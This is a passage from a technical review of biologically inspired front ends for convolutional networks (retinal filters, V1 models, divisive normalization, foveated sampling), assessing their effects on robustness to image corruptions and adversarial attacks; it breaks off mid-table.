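Compared with the VOneNet, the EVNet's extra stage gains one to two points on each kind of robustness but loses 2.5 points on clean images. That's a poor trade for anyone who mainly cares about corruptions, since PRIME improves a plain ResNet50 by 13.5 points on corrupted images without lowering its accuracy on clean ones. Once a network has trained with PRIME, either front end adds less than a point on corruptions. The EVNet keeps much more of its gain under attack, where it still adds 16 points.

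Most of the EVNet's average improvement across the distribution shifts comes from artificial changes to an image's texture and colour, and much less comes from natural shifts. Three of the five test sets are photographs restyled by software. The EVNet beats the plain network by 13 points on software-made pencil drawings and by 5.9 on software-made cartoons. The other two sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain real drawings, paintings and other renditions that people collected. The EVNet gains 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and loses 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

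All 12 attacks were versions of projected gradient descent, with 64 steps and gradients averaged over ten noise draws. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, accuracy was 0.4% for ResNet50, 30.4% for the VOneNet and 38.8% for the EVNet. At 4/255, the EVNet's accuracy fell to 3.0%. Piper and colleagues ran largely the same checks for gradient masking as Dapello and colleagues ran on VOneNets, with similar results, but they did not confirm the numbers with a different kind of attack. The paper's text and results table list different ℓ2 limits, which makes the 12-attack average hard to compare with other work.

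### Most of the retina turns out to be optional

Piper and colleagues retrained the EVNet with one part removed at a time. They tested these variants against only the six weakest attacks, so the attack figures are higher than those above.

| Network | Clean images | Corruptions | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 40.4 | 50.5 |
| Complete EVNet | 70.5 | 41.9 | 53.8 |
| No V1 block | 71.6 | 42.7 | 51.8 |
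| No noise in the retinal block | 72.6 | 41.9 | 48.5 |
| No parvocellular channels | 60.7 | 34.9 | 46.7 |
| No magnocellular channel | 70.3 | 42.2 | 54.0 |
| No light adaptation | 69.8 | 40.4 | 55.1 |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7 | 41.7 | 53.5 |

The gains from EVNet's retinal and V1 blocks added up fairly well on Tiny ImageNet, but they overlap almost completely on ImageNet. There, EVNet does slightly better on corrupted images with the retinal block alone than with both blocks.

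When Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the retinal block, they increased it in the V1 block to keep the overall variability the same. The network then did worse under attack than an ordinary VOneNet. The EVNet's advantage over the VOneNet against attacks therefore seems to come from adding noise earlier, with the retinal filters contributing little by themselves.

Removing the magnocellular channel or contrast normalization made the model less like V1 but hardly changed its robustness. Its match to 22 measured V1 response properties fell from 0.826 to 0.763 without the magnocellular channel and to 0.768 without contrast normalization. Shape bias is also a poor guide to robustness. It is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape, as people tend to do, when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture. Shape bias rose from 18.8% in ResNet50 to 48.9% in the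 EVNet, but it was highest, at 77.8%, in the network without parvocellular channels, which did worse than the complete EVNet on every measure in the table.

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, got a similar result when they added several V1 properties to a network. They froze the brain-aligned layers and retrained only the classifier on Tiny ImageNet. Only one addition, a tuned form of normalization, improved overall accuracy on corrupted images, from 27.8% to 28.3%.

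### Combining V1 models that fail differently

Combining several V1 models might help where a single one does not. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, built eight versions of the VOneBlock, each in front of a ResNet18. These were the standard version, one without noise, one with less noise, three restricted to low, middle or high spatial frequencies, one with only simple cells and one with only complex cells.

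Each version beat the plain ResNet18 on at least one of the four corruption groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), but none beat it on all four. The standard and low-frequency versions did better on noise and blur but worse on weather and digital artefacts. Fine filters carry detail that helps with clean images, but blur removes that detail and pixel noise obscures it. Coarse filters are less vulnerable to both but discard information the network needs at other times.

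Baidya and colleagues then averaged the output scores of all eight networks. This ensemble matched the plain ResNet18 on clean images and was 38% more accurate in relative terms on corrupted ones, with gains on 13 of the 15 corruption types. If the plain ResNet18's accuracy were 22%, as in the later EVNet experiments, a 38% gain would be about eight percentage points.

The ensemble with varied front ends did better on every group of corruptions than ensembles of eight standard VOneNets or eight plain ResNet18s that differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging several networks usually helps whatever they contain, but this comparison shows that the variety of front ends contributed something beyond the averaging. The experiment did not include an ensemble of eight networks with varied filters unrelated to V1.

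Running eight networks also takes a lot of compute, so Baidya and colleagues trained single networks to reproduce the ensemble's outputs, a technique called distillation. A distilled VOneNet without noise beat the plain ResNet18 by 13% on corruptions, again in relative terms, while keeping 98% of its clean accuracy. Distillation did little for a plain ResNet18 or a VOneNet with noise.

### Fixed Gabor layers, inhibition and competition

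A simpler design keeps the Gabor filters and drops the rest of the VOneBlock. In 2020 Malhotra, Evans and Bowers used it to study shortcuts, cues that predict the category in the training set but have nothing to do with the object. They added such cues to photographs, in the extreme case a single pixel that indicated the category. Ordinary CNNs learned to rely on the pixel. Networks with fixed Gabor filters relied on it less, which makes sense because a filter that covers many pixels barely responds to one. In 2022 Evans, Malhotra and Bowers reported that banks of fixed Gabor filters also made networks more tolerant of noise and better at generalising to new kinds of test images. Neither result is strong evidence about how these networks handle adversarial attacks, which can spread a small change over the whole area of a filter.

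Push-pull inhibition changes how a filter responds. Some V1 neurons are excited by their preferred pattern and suppressed by the same pattern with light and dark reversed. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov built this into a CNN layer in 2020:

$$r=\max(0,\,k*x)-\alpha\,\max(0,\,-k^{\uparrow}*x)$$

The first term is the "push", an ordinary filter k applied to the image x. The second is the "pull", which uses an enlarged copy of the filter, k↑, with its sign reversed, and α sets the strength of the pull. A clean edge mostly drives the push, but noise tends to drive both, so subtracting the pull removes part of the response to noise. The filter k is learned, unlike the filters in a VOneBlock. Strisciuglio and his co-authors put the layer at the front of standard CNNs, trained them on clean digits and small photographs, and found higher accuracy on corrupted versions of those images.

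The difference in size between the two filters matters because, if they were the same size and α were 1, only one term could be active at a time and the formula would reduce to the plain filter response k∗x. Piper and colleagues use this identity to leave push-pull out of their code while still claiming its effect. Their version is therefore linear and can't suppress noise the way the 2020 layer does.

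van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, carry the idea over to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other. Normally these attention weights are all positive. The new method computes a second set that favours the least related patches, subtracts it from the first and sets negative results to nearly zero. They report better generalization to unfamiliar images. But the inhibition acts in every layer, so this supports inhibition as a general design principle more than it supports a biological front end.

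Sparse coding goes further and makes all the filters compete. In the locally competitive algorithm, a common version, each unit has an internal state u and an output a:

$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt}=\Phi^{\top}x-u-(\Phi^{\top}\Phi-I)\,a,\qquad a=T_\lambda(u)$$

The columns of Φ are the units' preferred patterns, so Φᵀx measures how well each pattern matches the image. The term with ΦᵀΦ makes active units suppress others that prefer similar patterns. I is the identity matrix, τ sets how fast u changes, and T_λ sets a unit's output to zero unless its u exceeds the threshold λ. After many steps, only a few units remain active.

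In 2020 Paiton and colleagues argued that this competition protects against attacks. An ordinary unit gives the same response to all images along a flat surface in pixel space, whereas competition bends that surface around the unit's preferred pattern. To change the response, an attacker then has to add or remove something that looks like the pattern, which a person would be more likely to notice. In 2022 Teti and colleagues introduced LCANets, which are CNNs with a competitive first layer, and reported better robustness to both corruptions and attacks. But thresholds and long chains of computation are common causes of gradient masking, so the claim about attacks depends on testing with attacks that follow the gradient through the whole competition.

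### Contrast images for driving at night

Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, tested a retinal filter on a change in lighting that matters in practice. They trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from Cityscapes, which has no night scenes, and tested them on night scenes from the Dark Zurich and ACDC datasets.

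Their preprocessing converts the image to brightness or to opponent colours, or leaves red, green and blue as they are. It then blurs the result five times in succession, averages the five blurred copies and subtracts the average from the original. Flat regions end up near zero and edges stand out. An optional final step sets the weakest values to zero.

Performance on ordinary Cityscapes images stayed about the same, and all three colour versions improved on the night scenes. One of them left the colours unchanged, so opponent colour coding can't be essential. Sparsity wasn't the cause either, since the networks improved even without setting any values to zero. The benefit of sparsity is efficiency, as the networks still worked on inputs with up to 70% of the values set to zero, despite training without that step.

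### A gap-junction filter that hides its gradient

The largest adversarial gains among the recent retinal models come from Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, and they don't survive a proper attack. Gap junctions are channels through which electric current passes directly between neighbouring cells. The filter simulates one light-sensitive cell per pixel, and the voltage V of cell i follows

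$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

I_i is the current that the pixel produces, c_m is the cell's capacitance, and the term with g_L pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E_L. The sum over neighbours j smooths the image. When a cell's voltage differs from a neighbour's, current flows between them and reduces the difference, so an isolated bright or dark pixel spreads into its surroundings. A larger g_gap smooths more. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and each cell's largest absolute voltage, rescaled, becomes a pixel of the CNN's input.

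On grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, three CNNs with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks, while JPEG compression and reduced colour depth left accuracy at about 10%. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised the filtered networks' accuracy under attack to between 69% and 85%, close to their accuracy without an attack.

But the gradients for these attacks did not pass through the filter. Yue and colleagues also rewrote the filter as an equivalent 600-step recurrent network, through which gradients can flow. When they attacked that version end to end, the robustness disappeared under both attacks. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. The main results already showed one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, because two of the three noise-trained networks were more accurate under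 the iterative attack than under the one-step attack (for example, 83.1% against 75.7% for ResNet50).

Yue and colleagues defend the filter on the grounds that the brain has no such gradient either, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But the filter still fails as a defence against white-box attacks, because the attacker is outside the system and can compute the gradient from the published equations.

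### Which gains repeat

The next table compares the combined, retinal and contrast front ends. Gains are in percentage points over the plain network unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the main experiments did not cover that measure.

| Method | Stage imitated | Dataset | Base network | Corruption gain | Adversarial gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVNet, 2024 | Retina, thalamus, V1 | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 3.9 | – | – |
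| EVNet, 2025 | Retina, thalamus, V1, with noise | ImageNet | ResNet50 | 2.8 | 20.0 | Projected gradient descent, 12 settings |
| Eight V1 variants | V1 | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 38% (relative) | – | – |
| Sparse contrast | Retina | Cityscapes, then night scenes | Five segmentation networks | – (better at night) | – | – |
| Gap-junction filter | Light-sensitive cells | CIFAR-10, grey-scale | ResNet50, VGG19, Inception V3 | – | None once gradients pass through the filter | One-step and projected gradient descent |

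The most consistent gain is better accuracy on noisy images. It appears with VOneNets, both versions of the EVNet, and fixed Gabor layers. When Piper and colleagues put their front end on two smaller networks, accuracy on noisy images rose from 18.7% to 30.7% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 6.4% to 20.0% for CORnet-Z. Those networks lost more accuracy on clean images, 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively. Accuracy on blurred images also improves, though usually by less.

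The results diverge on weather corruptions, probably because of internal noise. On Tiny ImageNet, the noise-free EVNet was more accurate on snow, frost and fog. With noise added, the ImageNet version's accuracy on weather corruptions fell from 36.1% to 30.6%, and both smaller networks also lost accuracy on them.

Robustness to weak attacks also carries over to all three base networks, but only in models with internal noise. The evidence is not fully independent, because Tiago Marques co-wrote the original VOneNet paper, both EVNet papers, the study of combined variants and the paper by Barbulescu and colleagues.

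## What does divisive normalization add?

V1-style front ends improve accuracy on noisy images fairly consistently, but they often lose accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Divisive normalization is the part of the biological model that should help there. It divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of other neurons, so an edge in a washed-out image can produce nearly the same response as the same edge in a clear one. The Neocognitron, a forerunner of today's CNNs, already contained a divisive step (Hadji and Wildes, 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*).

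### Dividing by the neighbours

The standard formula, which Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, fitted to recordings from monkeys, is

$$z_l=\frac{y_l^{\,n}}{\sigma^{n}+\sum_k p_{kl}\,y_k^{\,n}}$$

Here y_l is neuron l's driving input, the response it would give without normalization, and z_l is its normalized response. The power n sets how steeply responses grow. The sum runs over the normalization pool, a group of neurons that usually includes neuron l, and the weight p_kl sets how strongly neuron k suppresses neuron l. The constant σ keeps the denominator above zero and sets how strong the inputs must be before the division has much effect.

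Take two neurons that pool each other and themselves with weights of 1, and let n = 2 and σ = 1. Driving inputs of 10 and 5 give

$$\frac{100}{1+100+25}\approx 0.79\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{25}{1+100+25}\approx 0.20$$

Doubling both inputs to 20 and 10 gives outputs of 0.80 and 0.20. The outputs hardly change because the doubling multiplies the numerator and nearly all of the denominator by four.

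Brighter light multiplies every pixel value by about the same factor, and higher contrast multiplies the responses of edge filters in a similar way. Division cancels this shared factor. If fog cuts the two inputs from 10 and 5 to 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.67 and 0.17, so the first neuron loses 16% of its output instead of 80%. The correction fails when the inputs are well below σ. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 give outputs of only about 0.04 and 0.01, so very faint detail stays faint.

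Divisive normalization can't remove noise by cancelling a shared factor, because noise adds a different random amount to each response. If noise changes responses of 10 and 5 to 10 and 8, the outputs become 0.61 and 0.39, and their ratio falls from 4:1 to about 3:2. The problem is worse in blank parts of the image, where both inputs should be zero but noise of 3 and 1 gives outputs of 0.82 and 0.09, about what a strong edge would produce. A larger σ would suppress this false edge but also weaken the correction for fog.

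### The normalizers that networks already use

Most modern networks contain some form of normalization. *Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2017) treats batch and layer normalization as special cases of divisive normalization. The methods use similar formulas but pool over very different sets of activations.

| Operation | What it pools | Subtracts the mean | Weights within the pool |
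|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | Other features, nearby positions or both, in one image | No | Can differ for every pair of units, and can be learned |
| AlexNet's local response normalization | A few adjacent channels at one position, in one image | No | Equal and fixed |
| Batch normalization | One unit or channel across a batch of training images | Yes | Equal and fixed |
| Layer normalization | All units in a layer, for one image | Yes | Equal and fixed |

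Batch and layer normalization usually have learned parameters too, but these only rescale and shift the result. They don't determine which units suppress which.

Once a network is trained, batch normalization normally switches to dividing by averages stored during training, so the divisor is the same for a foggy photograph as for a clear one. Layer normalization does adapt to the current image, but in a CNN it typically uses one divisor for the entire layer, so it can't brighten the shaded half of a street without also brightening the sunny half.

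### Which neighbours V1 neurons seem to use

The formula doesn't specify which neurons belong in the normalization pool. In the textbook model, all neurons that respond to the same spot contribute equally, whatever their preferred orientation. Burg and colleagues instead learned the weights from recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys that watched a rapid sequence of natural images and textures. Their model had 32 filters that could suppress one another to any degree.

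Without normalization, the model explained 46.6% of the predictable variance in the responses, which excludes variation between repetitions. Learned normalization raised this to 49.6%, and a three-layer CNN reached 52.3%. Normalization therefore closed 52% of the gap between the simple model and the CNN, but only 41% when the normalization pool ignored orientation.

The learned weights were largest between filters with similar orientations. If the neuron with an input of 5 in the example prefers the perpendicular orientation and has a weight of only 0.1 in the first neuron's pool, the first neuron's output is 0.97 instead of 0.79. Layer normalization uses equal weights, so it approximates this selective pooling poorly. But selective pooling improved explained variance by only about 0.6 points, and the experiment covered suppression within the receptive field, not from the region around it.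 Burg and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted neural responses, so whether selective pooling makes a network more robust remains open.

### Gains in object recognition

Miller, Chung and Miller (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, tested divisive normalization with a selective pool in AlexNet. They arranged each layer's features along a line and made the influence between features decay exponentially with distance, with learned parameters. They added this to networks with no other normalization and to networks that already used batch, layer or group normalization (a version of layer normalization that pools subsets of channels).

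Adding divisive normalization always raised accuracy in the networks with batch, group or no normalization, generally by one or two percentage points on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Divisive normalization therefore contributes something that batch normalization doesn't. It also made activity within its layers sparser, while the standard normalizers made it less sparse. However, the accuracy gains are in ordinary recognition and are little evidence of robustness.

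The main result on corruptions comes from *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* (Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues, 2022). They added a divisive normalization layer to the V1 stage of a VOneNet. The new network kept 99% of the standard base model's accuracy on clean images and was 18% more accurate in relative terms on corrupted images, which would, for example, raise an accuracy of 22% to about 26%.

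The base model lacks both the V1 filters and the normalization, so the 18% gain can't be credited to normalization alone. In the 2024 EVNet paper, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, a V1 block without divisive normalization improved a ResNet18 by about 10% in relative terms on Tiny ImageNet. If the two experiments are comparable, this suggests that the filters account for more than half of the gain. The EVNet paper does report that adding normalization to the V1 model further improves robustness, but Tiago Marques co-wrote both papers, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

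Other ablations suggest that the extra benefit is small. Normalization added half a point or less on corrupted images in both the ImageNet EVNet and the network of Pogoncheff and colleagues. The EVNet's contrast normalization also didn't prevent the network's losses on weather corruptions, where the formula suggests it should help most. In the work of Cirincione and colleagues, normalization made the network more like V1 in how its responses changed with contrast and with patterns in the surround, but not in every property they measured.

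### Street scenes in fog and at night

The clearest gains come from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. In *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022) trained a U-Net on clear daytime scenes from Cityscapes and tested it on the same kind of scenes with simulated fog. A U-Net is a CNN that compresses an image into features and then expands them into a full-size map of labels. The normalization layers used learned weights over nearby positions and all channels, with the powers fixed at 1 to keep training stable.

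The networks were scored by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect score is 1. Four normalization layers at successive stages of the compressing half raised the score from 0.73 to 0.78 on clear images and from 0.39 to 0.46 in heavy fog. A single layer applied directly to the pixels lowered the score in light and medium fog and helped only in heavy fog. This fits the argument that fog mostly weakens textures, which a network can rescale only after its filters have detected them.

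The absolute gain from divisive normalization rises only from 0.05 to 0.07 as the fog thickens. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues emphasize the relative gain, which grows from 6.8% to 17.9%, mainly because the plain network's score falls.

A follow-up, *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?* (Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2024), makes a stronger case. It mainly compares U-Nets with four normalization layers to U-Nets with none, averaged over ten training runs each. The table gives their scores after training on clear scenes alone and after training on clear and foggy scenes together.

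| Test images | Clear training, plain | Clear training, normalized | Clear and fog training, plain | Clear and fog training, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Light fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Real night scenes | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| CARLA driving simulator | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
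| Scenes from the game GTA-V | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

After clear-weather training, the absolute gain from normalization grows from 0.02 on clear images to 0.08 in medium and heavy fog, so normalization does reduce the damage from fog. Foggy training images help far more, raising the plain network's heavy-fog score from 0.40 to 0.77. With that training, normalization adds only 0.01. Training on fog therefore makes sense when fog is expected. Normalization is more useful for unanticipated changes, since even after fog training it added 0.09 on the simulator's scenes, which neither network had seen.

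Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also gradually changed the lighting and contrast of the same images and measured how much a network's new labels overlapped with its labels for the original. When they reduced light-dark contrast to 60%, the overlap was 0.65 for the plain network and 0.79 for the normalized one. Reducing brightness to 60% gave 0.74 and 0.78, respectively. Coloured light produced the largest differences, with overlaps of 0.37 and 0.75 under one hue. These figures measure consistency rather than correctness, since a network that gave every image the same labels would score 1. Normalization also improved accuracy under nearly all the coloured lights, and the exceptions were so saturated that they would rarely occur in real scenes.

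Both studies tested the changes for which the formula predicts a benefit, and neither tested noise. They didn't try batch or layer normalization in the same four places, so any operation that rescales activity might produce some of the gain.

### Batch normalization under noise and attack

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained the same CNNs with and without batch normalization. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 83.6% to 78.1%. It also lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, from 27% to 10%. The drop under noise was larger in a deeper network on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy over five strengths of Gaussian noise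 fell from 64.5% to 43.6%.

The results on noise didn't all carry over to ImageNet. Batch normalization improved some pretrained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs, but in all four pairs, the network with batch normalization did worse under adversarial attack.

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports the same drawback with other normalizers. The table shows ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with an ℓ2 attack limit of 0.25. Instance normalization pools each channel over all positions in one image.

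| Normalization | Clean images | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 28.0 |
| Batch | 76.5 | 19.5 |
| Group | 74.7 | 20.3 |
| Layer | 71.1 | 17.4 |
| Instance | 68.0 | 13.7 |

Divisive normalization may share the weakness of layer, group and instance normalization, because all four adapt to the current image. The only reassuring result so far is that removing contrast normalization from the EVNet hardly changed its accuracy under attack.

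These findings are compatible with the gains in fog, because the two involve different kinds of change to the image. In one experiment, Benz and colleagues found that VGG16 networks, another kind of CNN, did worse on noise with normalization than without it but better on fog and low contrast. With batch normalization, one of Galloway and colleagues' networks lost 12 points on Gaussian noise and gained about five on low contrast, but a smaller network lost accuracy on both.

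A trained batch-normalized network doesn't adjust its divisor for fog, so its advantage in fog must come from what it learned. Benz and colleagues suggest that normalization helps a network learn more of the faint patterns that predict a category but that a small change can destroy. Noise wipes out those patterns, while fog and low contrast mostly damage broader ones. Divisive normalization helps more directly by rescaling the current image, but its formula doesn't prevent the network from learning faint patterns too.

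Division can also magnify small changes as they pass through a network. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that the Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalized network can grow exponentially with depth, even when the weights themselves never enlarge a signal. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input. Their construction starts with an input that varies in only a few directions and adds a little variation in a new one. Repeated normalization can enlarge the added variation until it dominates, much as normalization turned noise in a blank patch into an apparent edge in the two-neuron example.

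In their experiments on small images, noise that introduced new directions did far more damage than equally strong noise along existing directions. But the theorem describes the worst case, with specially chosen weights, and assumes that the divisor is computed from the current batch rather than from stored averages. It provides a plausible mechanism for the vulnerability but doesn't show how much of the vulnerability in ordinary trained networks arises this way.

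### Recent tests

In the closest test from 2026, *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues trained small networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units on a simple task, classifying the small pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. They randomly varied each picture's brightness in both training and testing. Ordinary layer normalization improved accuracy, especially when the brightness varied widely.

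Eyono and colleagues then replaced layer normalization with inhibitory units that learned to subtract from and divide the activity of the others. These units kept activity in the intended range, but the network still did worse than with layer normalization. It matched layer normalization only when they also normalized the error signals that travel backwards during training, and subtracting the mean from those signals alone was enough. In this task, the benefit of normalization therefore came mostly from better learning rather than steadier responses. Part of the segmentation networks' gain may come from the same effect, because their training signals also passed through the division.

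The 2025 EVNet ablation remains the most informative recent test on full-size photographs, and it used a ResNet50. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether learned divisive normalization makes vision transformers or large pretrained models more robust. Transformers already use layer normalization throughout, so such a test would have to show that local, learned weights improve on layer normalization's equal weights.

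## Does foveated sampling make recognition more robust?

The front ends described so far process every part of an image in the same way, but the eye samples a scene much more finely at the fovea than further out. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) gives the smallest gap between neighbouring cones, the cells that provide sharp colour vision, as about 27 seconds of arc (less than a hundredth of a degree). People make up for the coarse periphery by moving their eyes to bring different parts of a scene onto the fovea in turn.

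A foveated network gets a similarly uneven view of its input, sharp around a fixation point and coarser further out. If it then resists attacks better, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Coarse sampling removes fine detail, and some of the perturbation may go with it.
- The network averages its scores over several fixations, so a perturbation has to work in most of them.
- The fixations are random or unknown to the attacker, who therefore optimizes for the wrong view.
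- A crop around the object removes the background, along with any clutter or perturbation there.

None of these requires an eye-like layout. An ordinary network can also blur its input, average over several crops or choose crops at random, so the case for foveation depends on comparisons with ordinary networks that do the same.

### Three ways to imitate the fovea

The standard mathematical description of foveated sampling is the log-polar map, which also approximates how V1 lays out the visual field. It sends a point at distance r and angle θ from the fixation point to the coordinates

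$$u=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{r}{a}\Big),\qquad v=\theta$$

The constant a sets the size of the central region. Samples at equal steps in u form rings around the fixation point, and the gap between rings is (r + a) times the step. Well outside the centre, doubling the distance from the fixation point therefore roughly doubles the gap between samples, both along and between rings, and cuts their density to about a quarter.

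Models imitate this in three ways. They crop a region around the fixation point, blur the image more with distance from it, or resample the image onto a non-uniform grid. (Another family keeps texture statistics in the periphery instead of a coarse picture.)

For example, a 240 × 240 pixel image has 57,600 values per colour channel. The fixation point is at the centre, and the log-polar grid uses a = 10 pixels and 64 directions. If the step in u equals the angle between directions, 2π/64 ≈ 0.098, the grid needs ln(1 + 120/10)/0.098 ≈ 26 rings to reach the edge.

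| Method | Values kept | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Crop of 40 × 40 pixels | 1,600 | 3% of the image, in full detail |
| Log-polar grid, 26 rings × 64 directions | 1,664 | A circle reaching the edges, with gaps between rings growing from about 1 pixel to 13 |
| Blur that grows with distance | 57,600 | The whole image, with less and less detail further out |
| Four nested crops, each shrunk to 40 × 40 | 6,400 | The whole image, at four levels of detail |

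The blurred image has as many pixels as the original, so blurring saves no computation. But neighbouring pixels in the periphery are nearly identical, and if the blur at each point is about as wide as the local spacing of the log-polar grid, the blurred image carries roughly as much information as the log-polar one. Blurring also leaves the image's geometry intact, so an ordinary CNN can process the blurred image without having to learn distorted shapes.

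### Crops and nested samples

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) used the simplest method, cropping a region of the image, resizing it to fit the network's input and discarding the rest. The attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct category out of a network's top five answers. One attack lowered AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the attacked images to a hand-drawn box around the object raised accuracy to 78.0%. Averaging over three crops from a saliency model, which predicts the parts of an image that attract attention, raised it to 70.8%.

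Their explanation is that a CNN behaves almost linearly when the image changes slightly around an object that it recognises. If T is the crop, x the image, ε the perturbation and w the network's local weights, the score for the correct category is roughly

$$f(T(x+\varepsilon))\approx w^{\top}T(x)+w^{\top}T(\varepsilon)$$

The network has learned during training to recognise objects at different positions and sizes, so the crop hardly changes the first term. But the perturbation works only if it lines up with the weights, and the crop shifts it out of alignment, so the second term shrinks.

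The near-complete recovery overstates the benefit. The smallest perturbation that fools the network only just changes its answer, so weakening it even slightly can restore the right one. The gain was still large with perturbations of a fixed average size (5.3 steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale), where AlexNet's accuracy rose from 11.7% without a crop to 54.0% with the hand-drawn box and 49.9% with the saliency crops.

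Two controls show that neither removing the background nor averaging over crops explains most of the gain in accuracy. Luo and colleagues recomputed the smallest perturbation for images already cropped to the object, and this perturbation lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 1.8%. A slight shift of the crop raised accuracy to 76.8%, though there was hardly any background left to remove. At the fixed size, averaging over ten shifted crops gave 36.3%, compared with 33.0% for a single one. Lost detail is also an unlikely cause, since the shifted crops kept the object at its original scale.

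The remaining possible source of robustness is that the attacker does not know which crop the model will use. The 1.8% result shows that an attack computed for a particular crop works on that crop. Luo and colleagues propose switching to a different crop after the attack is computed, but a better-informed attacker would look for a perturbation that works across many crops. They did not test such an attack.

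Poor fixations reduced accuracy mainly under attack. At the fixed perturbation size, accuracy was 40.2% with three crops picked at random from a standard set of ten (five positions, each also mirrored), almost ten points lower than with three saliency crops. On clean images the difference was under half a point. The standard crops are large and usually contain the object, so a crop that missed it would reduce accuracy much more.

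Reddy and colleagues tested two networks that kept the periphery. The "retinal" network received an image resampled so that sample density fell exponentially with distance from the fixation point. The "cortical" network used the four nested crops from the table above, each with its own branch, to imitate the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. Both networks trained with random fixations. In testing, each network averaged its scores over five preset fixations, at the centre and towards the corners, so the attacker faced no randomness. The attack gradients also passed through the sampling step.

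They compared these networks with an ordinary ResNet and with a "coarse fixations" network, a good control for averaging because it applied an ordinary ResNet to five plain crops and averaged the scores. On clean ImageNet images, the ordinary ResNet scored 59.5%, the coarse fixations network 61.3%, the retinal network 62.9% and the cortical network 56.3%.

Under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two foveated networks beat the better baseline by 0 to about 30 points, depending on the dataset and attack. Larger perturbations removed the advantage. Averaging therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an eye-like layout from the effect of losing fine detail, which comes with it. Most of the tests used only ten hand-picked, visually distinct categories and five attack steps. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially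 trained network was more robust than either foveated network.

### Blur, colour loss and noise

R-Blur, short for Retina Blur, leaves every pixel in place. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, built it in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, to imitate the variable firing of light-sensitive cells.
2. Make a colour copy and a grey copy.
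3. Blur each copy with a Gaussian whose width depends on the distance from the fixation point.
4. Mix the copies so that the result gets greyer as well as blurrier with distance.

The width of the blur, in pixels, is

$$\sigma = 0.05\,W\,(1-D)$$

where W is the width of the visual field in pixels and D is the estimated sharpness of vision at that point. For a 224-pixel image and a D of 0.5, σ is 5.6 pixels. The network trains on random fixation points. In testing, a model of human gaze called DeepGaze-III picks five points in succession, and the network averages its scores over them.

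Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with Reddy and colleagues' retinal sampling, a VOneBlock and adversarial training. They also included a network that averages its scores over five slightly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, averaged over several attack strengths and 17 corruption types.

| Network | Clean images | Corruptions | White-box attacks |
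|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
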